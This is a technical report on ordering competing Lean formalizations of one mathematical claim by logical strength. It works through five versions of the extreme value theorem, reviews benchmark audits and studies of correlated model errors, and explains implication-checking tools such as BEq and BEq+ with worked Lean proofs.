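# Ordering formal versions of a theorem by logical strength

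## Background: why formal versions of one claim are compared with each other

Ordering formal versions of a theorem by logical strength is a way to compare several machine translations of one mathematical claim when no translation is known to be correct. The translations come from autoformalization, in which a language model translates a claim from ordinary mathematical English into the formal language of a proof assistant. If the model translates the same claim five times, the five results may well differ in meaning. Each result is a candidate, and all the candidates for one claim form a pool. A proof that one candidate implies another shows that the first is at least as strong as the second, and enough such proofs sort the pool from strongest to weakest.

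### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Lean, which appeared in 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), is the most important one for this report. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* describes, in outline, how it is used. The user imports definitions and earlier theorems from a library, writes a statement in Lean's language, and then proves it using tactics, which are commands that carry out a step of reasoning or search for one. Lean checks the result. The library, a community project called Mathlib, holds about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by Rothgang's count, many of them generated automatically by software.

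According to Lean's reference manual, proofs are checked by a minimal kernel, a small program that does nothing else. Every tactic has to produce a proof term, which is a proof written out in full in Lean's core language, and the kernel checks that term. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

The kernel receives a formal statement and its proof, but not the English sentence. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and describes four increasingly strict checks. The least strict is a pair of blue tick marks in the editor. The strictest is comparator, a tool that builds a suspect proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem it proves with a trusted copy of the statement. All four checks are useful only if the formal statement is the right one, so for comparator the trusted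 copy must be right.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that it is easy to write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis when it does not express the Riemann hypothesis. Lean will accept a valid proof of that statement whatever its name. The guidelines ask for a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim, which is sensible but slow. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real mismatch, in which Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from the collection of Paul Erdős's open problems. That version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

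### Five versions of one theorem

Take the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. To attain a maximum is to have a point in the set where the function is at least as large as anywhere else in the set. In Lean a faithful version might look like this:

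```lean
theorem A (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The brackets introduce a set K and a function f, then list the hypotheses. The last line is the conclusion. Here is A restated in words, with four alternative versions.

| Candidate | Hypotheses | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and nonempty; f is continuous on K | some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y in K | yes |
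| B | K is compact; f is continuous on K | as in A | no: K may be empty |
| C | as in A | for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes: take x = y |
| D | as in A, and K is empty | as in A | yes: no K qualifies |
| E | K is a closed interval [a, b] with a ≤ b; f is upper semicontinuous on K | as in A | yes |

A, B and C come from *The Faithfulness Gap*, where Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) write them in Lean and note that all three typecheck, meaning that Lean accepts them as well-formed statements. This report adds D and E.

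B fails only for the empty set, which is compact and on which every function is continuous, but which has no points, so no x exists. C swaps the two quantifiers. A requires one x that works for every y, whereas C lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y proves it without using compactness or continuity. Mohammad and Sheikh expect errors like C's to be the most likely in practice because the resulting statement is still provable, though that seems a better reason to think such errors survive filtering than to think models make them more often.

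D requires K to be both empty and nonempty. E covers fewer sets than A but more functions. An upper semicontinuous function may jump, as long as its value at the jump is not below the values it approaches from either side. E is a special case of a theorem in the third edition of the textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I*, which states that such functions attain a maximum on compact subsets of the real line.

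### Which version is faithful

A candidate is faithful when it means exactly what the informal claim means. Mohammad and Sheikh label A faithful, and it appears to fit this definition best. But the English sentence doesn't contain the word "nonempty", so its word-for-word translation is B, which is false.

Mathematicians often leave out the word "nonempty". The second edition of *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* states the theorem for "a compact set" without adding that the set must be nonempty. The English gloss in Mathlib's documentation does the same, although the formal theorem just above it has nonemptiness as an explicit hypothesis. In Mathlib, at least, B can't be defended by reading "compact" as excluding the empty set, because notes on the same page state that a half-open interval is compact only if it is empty. A is therefore faithful by the convention that readers supply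 the condition under which the sentence makes sense. The convention is a good one, but a translator has to know it already, because nothing in the sentence indicates it.

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, build this dependence into the definition of the task. For them a formalization is correct only relative to some chosen criterion of "means the same", and they separate that criterion from whatever computable test stands in for it in practice. Mohammad and Sheikh try to make the criterion itself exact. They imagine a probability distribution over the formal statements I that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the English sentence, and they count a candidate F as ε-faithful if

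Pr[ F ↔ I is provable ] ≥ 1 − ε.

This criterion allows several right answers, but taken literally it also accepts C. A and C are both theorems, so each can be proved separately in Lean, and any two provable statements are provably equivalent, whatever they are about. Provable equivalence is therefore too weak a test of whether two statements mean the same thing, and the informal definition is safer to keep.

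### Stronger and weaker

A statement S is at least as strong as T when S implies T. Weakening a theorem's hypotheses or strengthening its conclusion therefore gives a theorem at least as strong as the original, though people often get this rule backwards.

A theorem of the form "if H, then P" implies "if H and G, then P" for any extra hypothesis G, since anything that satisfies both H and G satisfies H. It also implies "if H, then Q" for any Q that follows from P. The direction rule is therefore that adding a hypothesis or weakening the conclusion gives a version at most as strong as the original, while dropping a hypothesis or strengthening the conclusion gives one at least as strong. The strength may stay the same. For example, adding "K is bounded" to A changes nothing, because A already assumes that K is compact, and compact sets are bounded.

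Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, list the usual ways to weaken a theorem: dropping half of an "and", adding an alternative with "or", replacing a named example with the claim that an example exists, and adding a hypothesis. The first three strengthen the theorem when applied inside a hypothesis, because anyone using the theorem then has less to prove.

In the pool, B drops a hypothesis of A, which makes it stronger than A but also false. D adds a hypothesis and is weaker than A. C is also weaker, because A requires a single x that works for every y, while C allows a different x for each y. E restricts the sets, which weakens the theorem, but it also asks less of the function, which strengthens it, so the direction rule doesn't settle how A and E compare. Two candidates are incomparable if neither implies the other.

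A formal statement can be weakened so much that it becomes true for a reason unrelated to the claim. Such a statement is trivialized, and C is the standard example because its proof contains no analysis. A vacuous statement, like D, is true only because its hypotheses can never all be true at once. Vacuous statements in practice are less obvious than D. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerned an infinite word with minimal period N, and the formal version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. Zero is below N, and it counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the requirement, so the theorem was vacuously true.

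The same paper gets the direction rule wrong in one place. It lists missing hypotheses among the faults that make a statement weaker than intended and easier to prove. Omitting a hypothesis actually makes a theorem stronger, and therefore harder to prove or, as with B, false. In one of the paper's own examples, a textbook exercise on linear maps assumes a finite-dimensional space, and the Lean version omits the assumption. The authors say that the result needs it, but the result holds without it because every subspace of any vector space has a complement under the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version is therefore a true and more general theorem from which the exercise follows, though it is still mildly unfaithful.

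### How often this goes wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released variants of five benchmarks for automatic provers, containing 10,318 problems. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about Lean's arithmetic, where 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers and division by zero gives zero, so a formula can look right but mean something else. Many of these warnings are harmless. A language model that reviewed the warnings from one benchmark dismissed about a third of them.

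The checkers backed 398 findings with a proof that something was wrong. Half of these, 199, are problems that the file declares as axioms, so a prover could "solve" them by citing them. This is a serious fault in a benchmark but not a mistranslation. Another 79 are counterexamples to statements that are false in the way B is. The authors warn against reading any of these totals as error rates, since several variants are copies of one another.

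*Ground False*, another audit from 2026, found that 104 of the 367 statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, were false and another 100 were not false but still unfaithful, more than half in all. In six other benchmarks, the unfaithful share ranged from 4.8% to 60%, and the audit attributes this range mainly to how carefully people had curated each one. A pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh found some change of meaning in 19% of the statements newly produced by a leading autoformalizer for graduate-level analysis.

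A formal statement that is too strong may be unprovable, which lowers provers' scores, while one that is too weak can raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems whose original versions were unprovable. Two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Provers scored lower when the same team tested them on a repaired edition of ProofNet, in which people had corrected a number of weakened statements. In a benchmark with both kinds of error, the two effects can partly cancel out, and the total score will not show this.

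### Several candidates and no reference

All these audits could rely on a corrected edition, a counterexample, or a person with time to read. Li and colleagues likewise assume a reference, meaning a formal statement that people have accepted as a correct translation, and check whether a new candidate is equivalent to it. Often no reference exists, because there is little need for a machine to produce a formal statement if someone has already written a correct one. The ProofNet figures are also a reason for some caution about the references that do exist.

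Acar and Goldweber (2026) study this situation in *Safe Autoformalization*, using security rules instead of theorems. Asked to formalize "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", a model might produce any of four policies, requiring mutual certificates plus a signed token, mutual certificates plus an approved network address, certificates alone, or any valid credential. A policy that is too weak lets an unsafe system pass, and one that is too strong rejects a sound system. Acar and Goldweber point out that the version the model produces most often is not guaranteed to be the intended one.

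Unlike the English sentence, the candidates in a pool are all formal statements, so an implication between two of them is also a formal statement, and the kernel can check a proof of it without a reference or a judge. But the proof doesn't show whether either candidate matches the English, so five candidates that share a misreading would be as easy to order by strength as five without it.

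## Collect candidates whose errors are as independent as possible

A strength order can't reveal a misreading that all the candidates share, so a good pool contains at least one faithful candidate, and its unfaithful ones go wrong in different ways. People usually build a pool by running the same prompt several times on one model, using several models, rewording the claim before translating it, or asking for a number of distinct versions in a single prompt. These methods have quite different effects on what the later comparison can show.

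### Samples, prompts and paraphrases

The usual argument for taking more than one sample comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*. They had GPT-4 translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, ten times each. On their two benchmarks, at least one of the ten translations was correct between 19.5 and 26.5 percentage points more often than the first one was, and tries after the tenth added little. One problem asks for the product of 0.666… and 6. Two of the four translations they print correctly use 2/3 for the recurring decimal, while the other two use 0.66 and 0.6666, which makes the theorem false.

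GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on ProofNet rose from 37.5% with one try to 59.6% with ten. But success means only that Lean accepted the output, a much lower bar than correctness.

Acar and Goldweber provide a better hint about newer models. They drew ten independent samples from Claude Opus 4.6 for each of 64 cloud-security properties, and for 44 of the properties all ten were logically equivalent. The model had a briefing on each property and a fixed vocabulary, which left it less room to vary than a mathematician's sentence would. Still, ten samples from a strong model may well all share one reading, right or wrong.

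In the other 20 cases, the pool split into more than one class of equivalent candidates. In a second study, Acar and Goldweber used one prompt that asked for ten distinct formalizations, and 152 of 176 pools split (86%, compared with 31% in the first study). The second study also added slightly altered versions of the original properties and left out the briefing, so some of the increase may come from vaguer input. But Acar and Goldweber say that asking for distinct candidates manufactures diversity. A model that has already written the faithful version must write nine others that differ from it.

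If the samples are independent, a reading that appears seven times out of ten is at least the one the model is most likely to produce. How often a reading appears means very little when the prompt asks for distinct versions, though the implications between the versions are still sound. Variety also doesn't guarantee a good candidate. In 10 of the 152 split pools, every candidate was too weak to guarantee the property.

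Acar and Goldweber also found that a single prompt tends to vary the reading in only one direction. When they asked for graded strengths, they got a chain with a single strongest version, but when they fixed a deployment, they got incomparable readings and no chain. To get both, they described two kinds of network and asked for a separate scale of strengths for each. For the extreme value theorem, a request for "stronger and weaker versions" might produce B and D but miss E, which both restricts the sets and relaxes the condition on the function.

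Rewording the claim also adds variety. Moore and Shah had language models translate formal statements back into English and then formalize the new English. On ProofNet, the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first tries that compiled rose from 37.5% to 47.2% with its own paraphrases, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 9.7% to about 7%. Wording clearly affects the output, but the experiment probably overstates how much paraphrasing can help a pool, because its paraphrases came from the formal statements and could mention conditions that the original English left out. For example, a paraphrase of candidate A would probably include the word "nonempty". Without a reference formalization, a model can only reword the English sentence, and any condition it adds or loses will affect every candidate made from that wording. Making one or two candidates from each of several wordings is therefore safer than making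 ten from one.

### When agreement is evidence

If several candidates turn out to be equivalent, either they are all faithful or they all contain the same error. A shared error is unlikely only if the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one candidate doesn't make the same error in another more likely.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Take three candidates, and suppose the only possible error is the one in B, leaving out the hypothesis that K is nonempty. Each candidate has a 10% chance of containing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three contain it is

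0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose that the model misreads the claim 8% of the time, and that when it does, every candidate contains the error. To keep the total for each candidate at 10%, let each one also make the error separately with probability q when the model has read the claim correctly. Then 0.08 + 0.92q = 0.10, so q is about 0.022, and the chance that all three candidates contain the error is

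0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.08.

That is 80 times higher, although no single candidate has become less reliable.

The effect on how much agreement can be trusted is just as large. If the errors are independent and all three candidates agree, the chance that they are wrong falls from 10% to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9³), or about 0.14%. With the shared misreading, it falls only to about 8.5%. More samples from the same model don't help, because they repeat the misreading. Candidates are likely to share the error in B, since the English sentence itself leaves out the word.

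### Errors that programmers and models share

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

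Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an antimissile system, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed. That total of 1,255 is about ten times the 126 or so that Knight and Leveson's model of independent failures implies.

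Programs from different universities shared faults, and roughly half of all the faults found involved more than one program. One fault was in a test for whether three points lie on a line. The angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, type-checking would have a similar effect on a pool of candidates. For example, Lean rejects a misspelled theorem name but accepts the swapped quantifiers in C.

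In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, using the original specification. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Many computed the circle through three points where the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents, and in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases. Groups of three programs that voted still did better than single programs, failing 131 times on average compared with 387. Much of that gain seems to come from outvoting the occasional bad program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

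*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, varying the language and the style of prompt. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but below 30% when every program in a group came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt, which suggests that adding a second model would improve a pool more than adding a second wording of the prompt.

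But a second model's errors are far from independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

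A mixed pool of answers can contain the right answer nearly every time without the right answer being the most common one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 of them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

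These studies suggest that shared errors are likely in autoformalization, but they don't show how common those errors are, because none of the studies used formal statements of theorems. They are still a reason to take a few candidates from each of several models rather than many from one. Recording which model and which wording produced each candidate is also useful, because agreement between two models is better evidence than agreement between two samples from one model.

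### The round trip as a second candidate

A second candidate can also come from the first. In a round trip, a model formalizes the claim, translates the formal statement back into English, and formalizes that English without seeing the original. A solver or prover then tests whether the two formal statements are equivalent.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and the set of rules, the two formalizations were equivalent in 44.7% to 67.1% of cases. When they differed, letting a model diagnose and redo the faulty step up to three times raised the share to between 78.9% and 94.7%.

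One author then read 25 of the original rules with their formalizations, without knowing which had passed. The author found a minor fault in 1 of the 14 that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed. Faults were more common among the failures, as expected, but the sample is tiny. The other 8 failures had a faithful first formalization, so a failed round trip is often a false alarm, perhaps because the meaning changed in the translation back.

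A pass is also weak evidence, because the second formalization depends on the first and an error in the first can survive the round trip. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a condition that both formalizations drop. The error in candidate C would probably survive too. An accurate translation of C back into English is "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", and an accurate formalization of that sentence is C again. The round trip might help with B, if the model adds the missing word "nonempty" the second time and produces A. A round-trip candidate is therefore worth adding to a pool, but its agreement with the candidate it came from should count for little, especially after repairs meant to make the two agree.

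The Texas rules were also an easier setting than Lean. The models had a prepared vocabulary for each area of law, and the solver decided every equivalence question in under a second. In *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark of translation between proof assistants, only about 11% of the Lean statements type-checked at each of the two formalization steps. Of roughly 490 round trips, 36 type-checked at both steps, and these had not yet been tested for equivalence.

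### Preparing the pool

The first step is to type-check every candidate against the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. A model can try to repair a candidate that fails, but it should see only that candidate and the error message. If it also sees the other candidates, it may copy their errors.

The next step is to put all the candidates into one file, since an implication between two statements needs both of them in the same context. Trouble arises when candidates bring their own definitions. Suppose the models that wrote A and C had each defined a property called AttainsMax:

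```lean
namespace CandA
def AttainsMax (f : ℝ → ℝ) (K : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
end CandA

namespace CandC
def AttainsMax (f : ℝ → ℝ) (K : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
end CandC
```

The two theorems would be word for word the same except for this definition. A script that kept only one definition for each name would turn C into A, or A into C, and the difference would be lost before anyone compared them. Separate namespaces, as here, keep both definitions. A definition that is identical in two candidates can go at the top of the file.

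Ordering n candidates by strength takes n(n − 1) checks, because each candidate may or may not imply each of the others. That is 20 checks for the five versions of the extreme value theorem, 90 for ten candidates and 380 for twenty. Li and colleagues tested only for equivalence in their 2024 work. Equivalence works in both directions at once, so they needed at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten candidates. At a limit of five minutes per check, ordering ten candidates by strength takes at most seven and a half hours of computing for a single claim.

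Most pools should not need a check for every ordered pair of candidates, because if A implies C and C implies D, then A implies D without a further proof. Ten equivalent candidates need only ten proofs if each proof shows that one candidate implies the next, and the last implies the first. Checks of false implications usually take the longest, because a prover may search until its time runs out. An eleventh candidate can require as many as 20 more checks. These are worth running for a translation by a new model, but not for another sample from a model that has already produced the same reading ten times.

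## State and prove one implication

You can check whether one candidate implies another by assuming the first without proof and trying to prove the second from it. In Lean, this takes one short file.

### B implies A

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem B (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

theorem A_from_B (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
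    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  exact B K f compact cont
```

The first line loads Mathlib. Theorem B is the antecedent, the statement assumed in the check. `by` opens a tactic proof, and its only tactic is `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, with a warning. The rest of the file can then use B like any other theorem.

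The goal is to prove the theorem A_from_B, which states candidate A word for word. The tactic `exact` completes the proof in one line by applying B to the set K and the function f, using A's hypotheses that K is compact and f is continuous. This gives the point x that A requires. The proof does not use the hypothesis `nonempty`, which B drops.

B is false, but Lean accepts it. This doesn't affect the implication, which concerns only what would follow if B were true, but it makes the file unsafe for anything else. Applied to the empty set, B gives a point of the empty set, and Lean can prove any statement from that contradiction. The file that collects the pool can keep all five statements, but each check should copy out only two of them and allow `sorry` only in the antecedent. Otherwise a search for a proof of A from C might use B.

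Applying A directly does not prove the converse, that A implies B. The conclusions match, but A requires a nonempty set, and B's hypotheses do not guarantee that K is nonempty.

### A implies C

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem A (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

theorem C_from_A (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
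    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro y hy
  obtain ⟨x, hx, hmax⟩ := A K f compact nonempty cont
  exact ⟨x, hx, hmax y hy⟩
```

C is about every y in K, so `intro y hy` picks an arbitrary y and names the fact that y is in K `hy`. The `obtain` line applies A to get a point x, the fact `hx` that x is in K, and the fact `hmax` that no value of f on K exceeds f(x). The last line supplies x as the point C requires, together with `hx` and the result of applying `hmax` to y. Taking x = y also proves C without A, so a proof that compiles may still show nothing about how A and C compare.

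### How programs search for these proofs

A pool of ten candidates can need 90 such checks, so people have automated the search. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) introduced BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), which is based on the idea that people regard two statements as equivalent when a short proof connects them.

For each direction, BEq sets up a file like those above and runs `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library and the current file for something that closes the goal in one step. The proof of A from B is a one-step proof of this kind. If `exact?` fails, a language model with 20 billion parameters writes up to 16 short proofs, using only eleven tactics: `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`. At least one proof must compile and use the antecedent. The proof of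 C above would not be allowed because it uses `obtain`, though `cases'` can do the same job.

The short list limits how much mathematics a proof can use. Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs labelled by four experts, and it accepted 72.9% of the equivalent pairs and none of the others. Without help from the model, `exact?` accepted 67.1% of the equivalent pairs.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the model with a fixed cascade of tactics called BEq+, which runs on an ordinary CPU and doesn't depend on random sampling. For each direction it tries three strategies:

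1. Run `exact?`, and accept the proof only if it uses the antecedent.
2. Match the antecedent's conclusion with the goal, using `apply`, or `convert` if they differ slightly. Then try to derive the antecedent's hypotheses from those of the goal.
3. Use `have` to add the antecedent's conclusion to the known facts, and try to finish with simplification, arithmetic or another library search.

Matching works well for A and B, whose conclusions are identical. For A and C, whose quantifiers come in different orders, `have` is more natural. Each proof attempt gets 60 seconds by default. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research mathematics, uses the same cascade with a 30-second limit. It also keeps one Lean process running so that Mathlib doesn't reload for every check.

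*ITPEval* also uses no model but stays closer to BEq's list of tactics. Its script writes a new file for each direction, renaming the antecedent `stmt_assumed` and the goal `beq_goal`. It runs `exact?` and accepts the suggestion only if it contains `stmt_assumed`. It then tries tactics such as `apply`, `rw` and `constructor`, each filled in so that a successful proof has to mention the antecedent. *ITPEval* applies the script to 322 Lean translations of competition problems from other proof assistants. The script proved both directions for 174 translations and neither for 132. For the other 16, it proved only that the reference implies the translation.

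A language model can also write the proof without a restricted list, using any tactic and any theorem in Mathlib. This finds more implications than a fixed cascade, but also gives the model more ways to prove the goal without using the antecedent. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) partly restricts the model. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to five attempts to prove a single theorem of the form "S if and only if T", with instructions to start with three simple tactics and use a few others only where necessary. Because both statements are inside one theorem, the file needs no `sorry`.

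Lean checks every proof, so a weak model can miss an implication but can't establish a false one. Liu and colleagues traced 10 of BEq's 19 missed equivalences to their model's failure to find a suitable proof. That model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably prove most of the ten.

### When a solver can decide

For some kinds of statement, a solver can decide whether one implies another. Acar and Goldweber write their candidates in first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over individual objects, and give them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether F implies G, the solver looks for a situation in which F is true and G is false. If there is none, F implies G. Otherwise, the solver can usually produce such a situation as a counterexample.

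In the payment example, a policy that requires mutual certificates and a signed token implies the policy that requires mutual certificates alone, because a conjunction implies each of its parts. The solver can prove that this second policy implies one that accepts any valid credential only if someone gives it the fact that a certificate is a valid credential.

Solvers are reliable on security rules like these because the rules use only a restricted part of logic. The extreme value theorem, by contrast, quantifies over all compact sets and all continuous functions, and no general decision procedure exists for such statements. Checking an implication in most of mathematics therefore means searching for a proof.

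### How many equivalences the fixed procedures find

Poiroux and colleagues also published ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 entries for testing such procedures. Each entry has an English statement from ProofNet, a reference, a model's translation and a label recording whether a person judged the translation equivalent to the English. The label is positive for 1,142 entries.

On this collection they compared BEq+ with a narrower check called BEqL, which runs only `exact?` and lets it use no theorem except the antecedent. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that really are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the procedure accepts. These are the scores as first published, in percent:

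| Length of reference | BEqL precision | BEqL recall | BEq+ precision | BEq+ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100.0 | 30.9 | 98.0 | 48.3 |
| Under 115 characters | 100.0 | 39.9 | 97.1 | 62.5 |
| 115 to 165 characters | 100.0 | 28.2 | 99.2 | 41.0 |
| Over 165 characters | 100.0 | 17.2 | 100.0 | 29.6 |

BEq+ accepted around 550 of the 1,142 equivalent translations and few of the non-equivalent ones. Recall falls steeply as statements get longer, presumably because a longer statement has more hypotheses to match, and failing to match any one of them makes the proof fail. Research-level theorems tend to be long, so recall on them may be lower than the overall figure.

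Part of the missing recall comes from the labels. Li and colleagues reran BEq+ on the test portion for their SemantEq paper. Recall was 48.8% with the published labels and 61.8% with their corrected labels, because they judged about a hundred fewer pairs equivalent.

Other labels wrongly mark equivalent statements as inequivalent. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that no integers x and y satisfy 7x³ + 2 = y³. The translation uses y without declaring it. Lean adds the missing variable automatically, so the translation means that for every y there is no such x. This is the same claim as the theorem, but the translation is labeled inequivalent.

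### When both sides are candidates

All the Lean procedures above were developed to compare a translation with a reference. That comparison needs only a yes or no, and the answer is no if either direction fails. With two candidates and no reference, each direction matters separately. A single "no" would not distinguish A and B from two unrelated theorems, although the proof above shows that B is at least as strong as A.

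*AIProver* treats the two directions separately for this reason, even though it has a reference. It uses BEq+'s cascade of tactics unchanged but calls it and interprets its outcome differently, so existing tools should need little work before they can order a pool.

The direction of the implication can also help locate the mistake. Liu and colleagues give two versions of the statement that sin(π/12) is an algebraic number, meaning a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. One version has `pi` where it should have `Real.pi`. Lean treats the unrecognized name as a variable, so the theorem becomes the false claim that sin(x/12) is algebraic for every real x. BEq correctly rejects the pair. The faulty version implies the correct one because π is one of the values the variable can take, but the converse fails. Someone who knows that the faulty version is strictly stronger can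 look for something that became too general.

In another of their pairs, a theorem about one polynomial is written with `f : Polynomial ℤ := ...`. This looks like a definition of f but only supplies a default value, so the theorem becomes the claim that every polynomial with integer coefficients is irreducible. Liu and colleagues prompted general-purpose models for translation with an example that contains the same mistake, so a pool made with that prompt could well share it.

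The experiments with BEq suggest how many one-way implications a yes-or-no verdict on equivalence hides. When Liu and colleagues ran `exact?` in only one direction, it accepted 64 of the 200 pairs, including 16 that experts had labelled inequivalent. These 16 are errors for an equivalence test, and requiring both directions removed them all. But some of them may be one-way implications that a strength order needs. In others, the proof may make no real use of the antecedent, and a strength order can't filter these out by requiring the second direction, because it counts each direction separately.

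*ITPEval* takes the imports and open namespaces from the reference's file. But two candidates may come with different imports and open namespaces, so the same short name can refer to different things. It is safer to write every name out in full before combining the candidates.

### What makes a check hard

Many true implications take more than one line to prove because the two statements use different definitions of the same notion. Mathlib defines `Prime` for elements of many algebraic structures and has a separate `Nat.Prime` for natural numbers. Liu and colleagues discuss two versions of a theorem about groups of order pq that differ mainly in which of these they use. A proof that one version implies the other has to convert the hypotheses on p and q with a library theorem and then apply the antecedent. This proof takes three lines, and BEq's model didn't find it. *ITPEval* has a similar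 case in which the reference builds a number from a list of its digits and the translation writes it as 10000 times one digit plus 1000 times the next, and so on.

Some differences that look like this are real. Take the theorem that a ring is commutative if x³ = x for every x in it. In one version, the conclusion is xy = yx. In another, it is `CommRing R`, which means only that the set R can carry the structure of some commutative ring, possibly with a different multiplication. Every nonempty set can, so this version is trivially true. Liu and colleagues count the pair as an equivalence that BEq failed to detect, but BEq's rejection of the pair was correct.

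The search can also miss an implication when the two statements use different types of numbers. In one *ITPEval* problem, the reference concludes that x − y = 14238 in the integers, and the translation concludes the same in the natural numbers. Subtraction in the natural numbers stops at zero, but a difference of 14238 can't be the result of stopping there, so each conclusion implies the other. *ITPEval* calls the translation strictly weaker because of this cutoff, but the search merely failed to prove one direction.

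In an example from Jana and colleagues, the type of a variable changes the strength of the statement. The problem describes a point at distance √n from the origin and asks for a proof that n = 52. In the reference, n can be any nonnegative real number, while in the translation it must be a positive whole number. The reference implies the translation, though the proof has to convert n from one type to the other. Proving the converse would first require showing that n is whole, which more or less means solving the problem.

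Jana and colleagues blame the quantifiers instead. The reference states that n = 52 for all x and y meeting the conditions, and the translation states that if such x and y exist, n = 52. But the two statements are logically equivalent, because neither x nor y appears in the conclusion.

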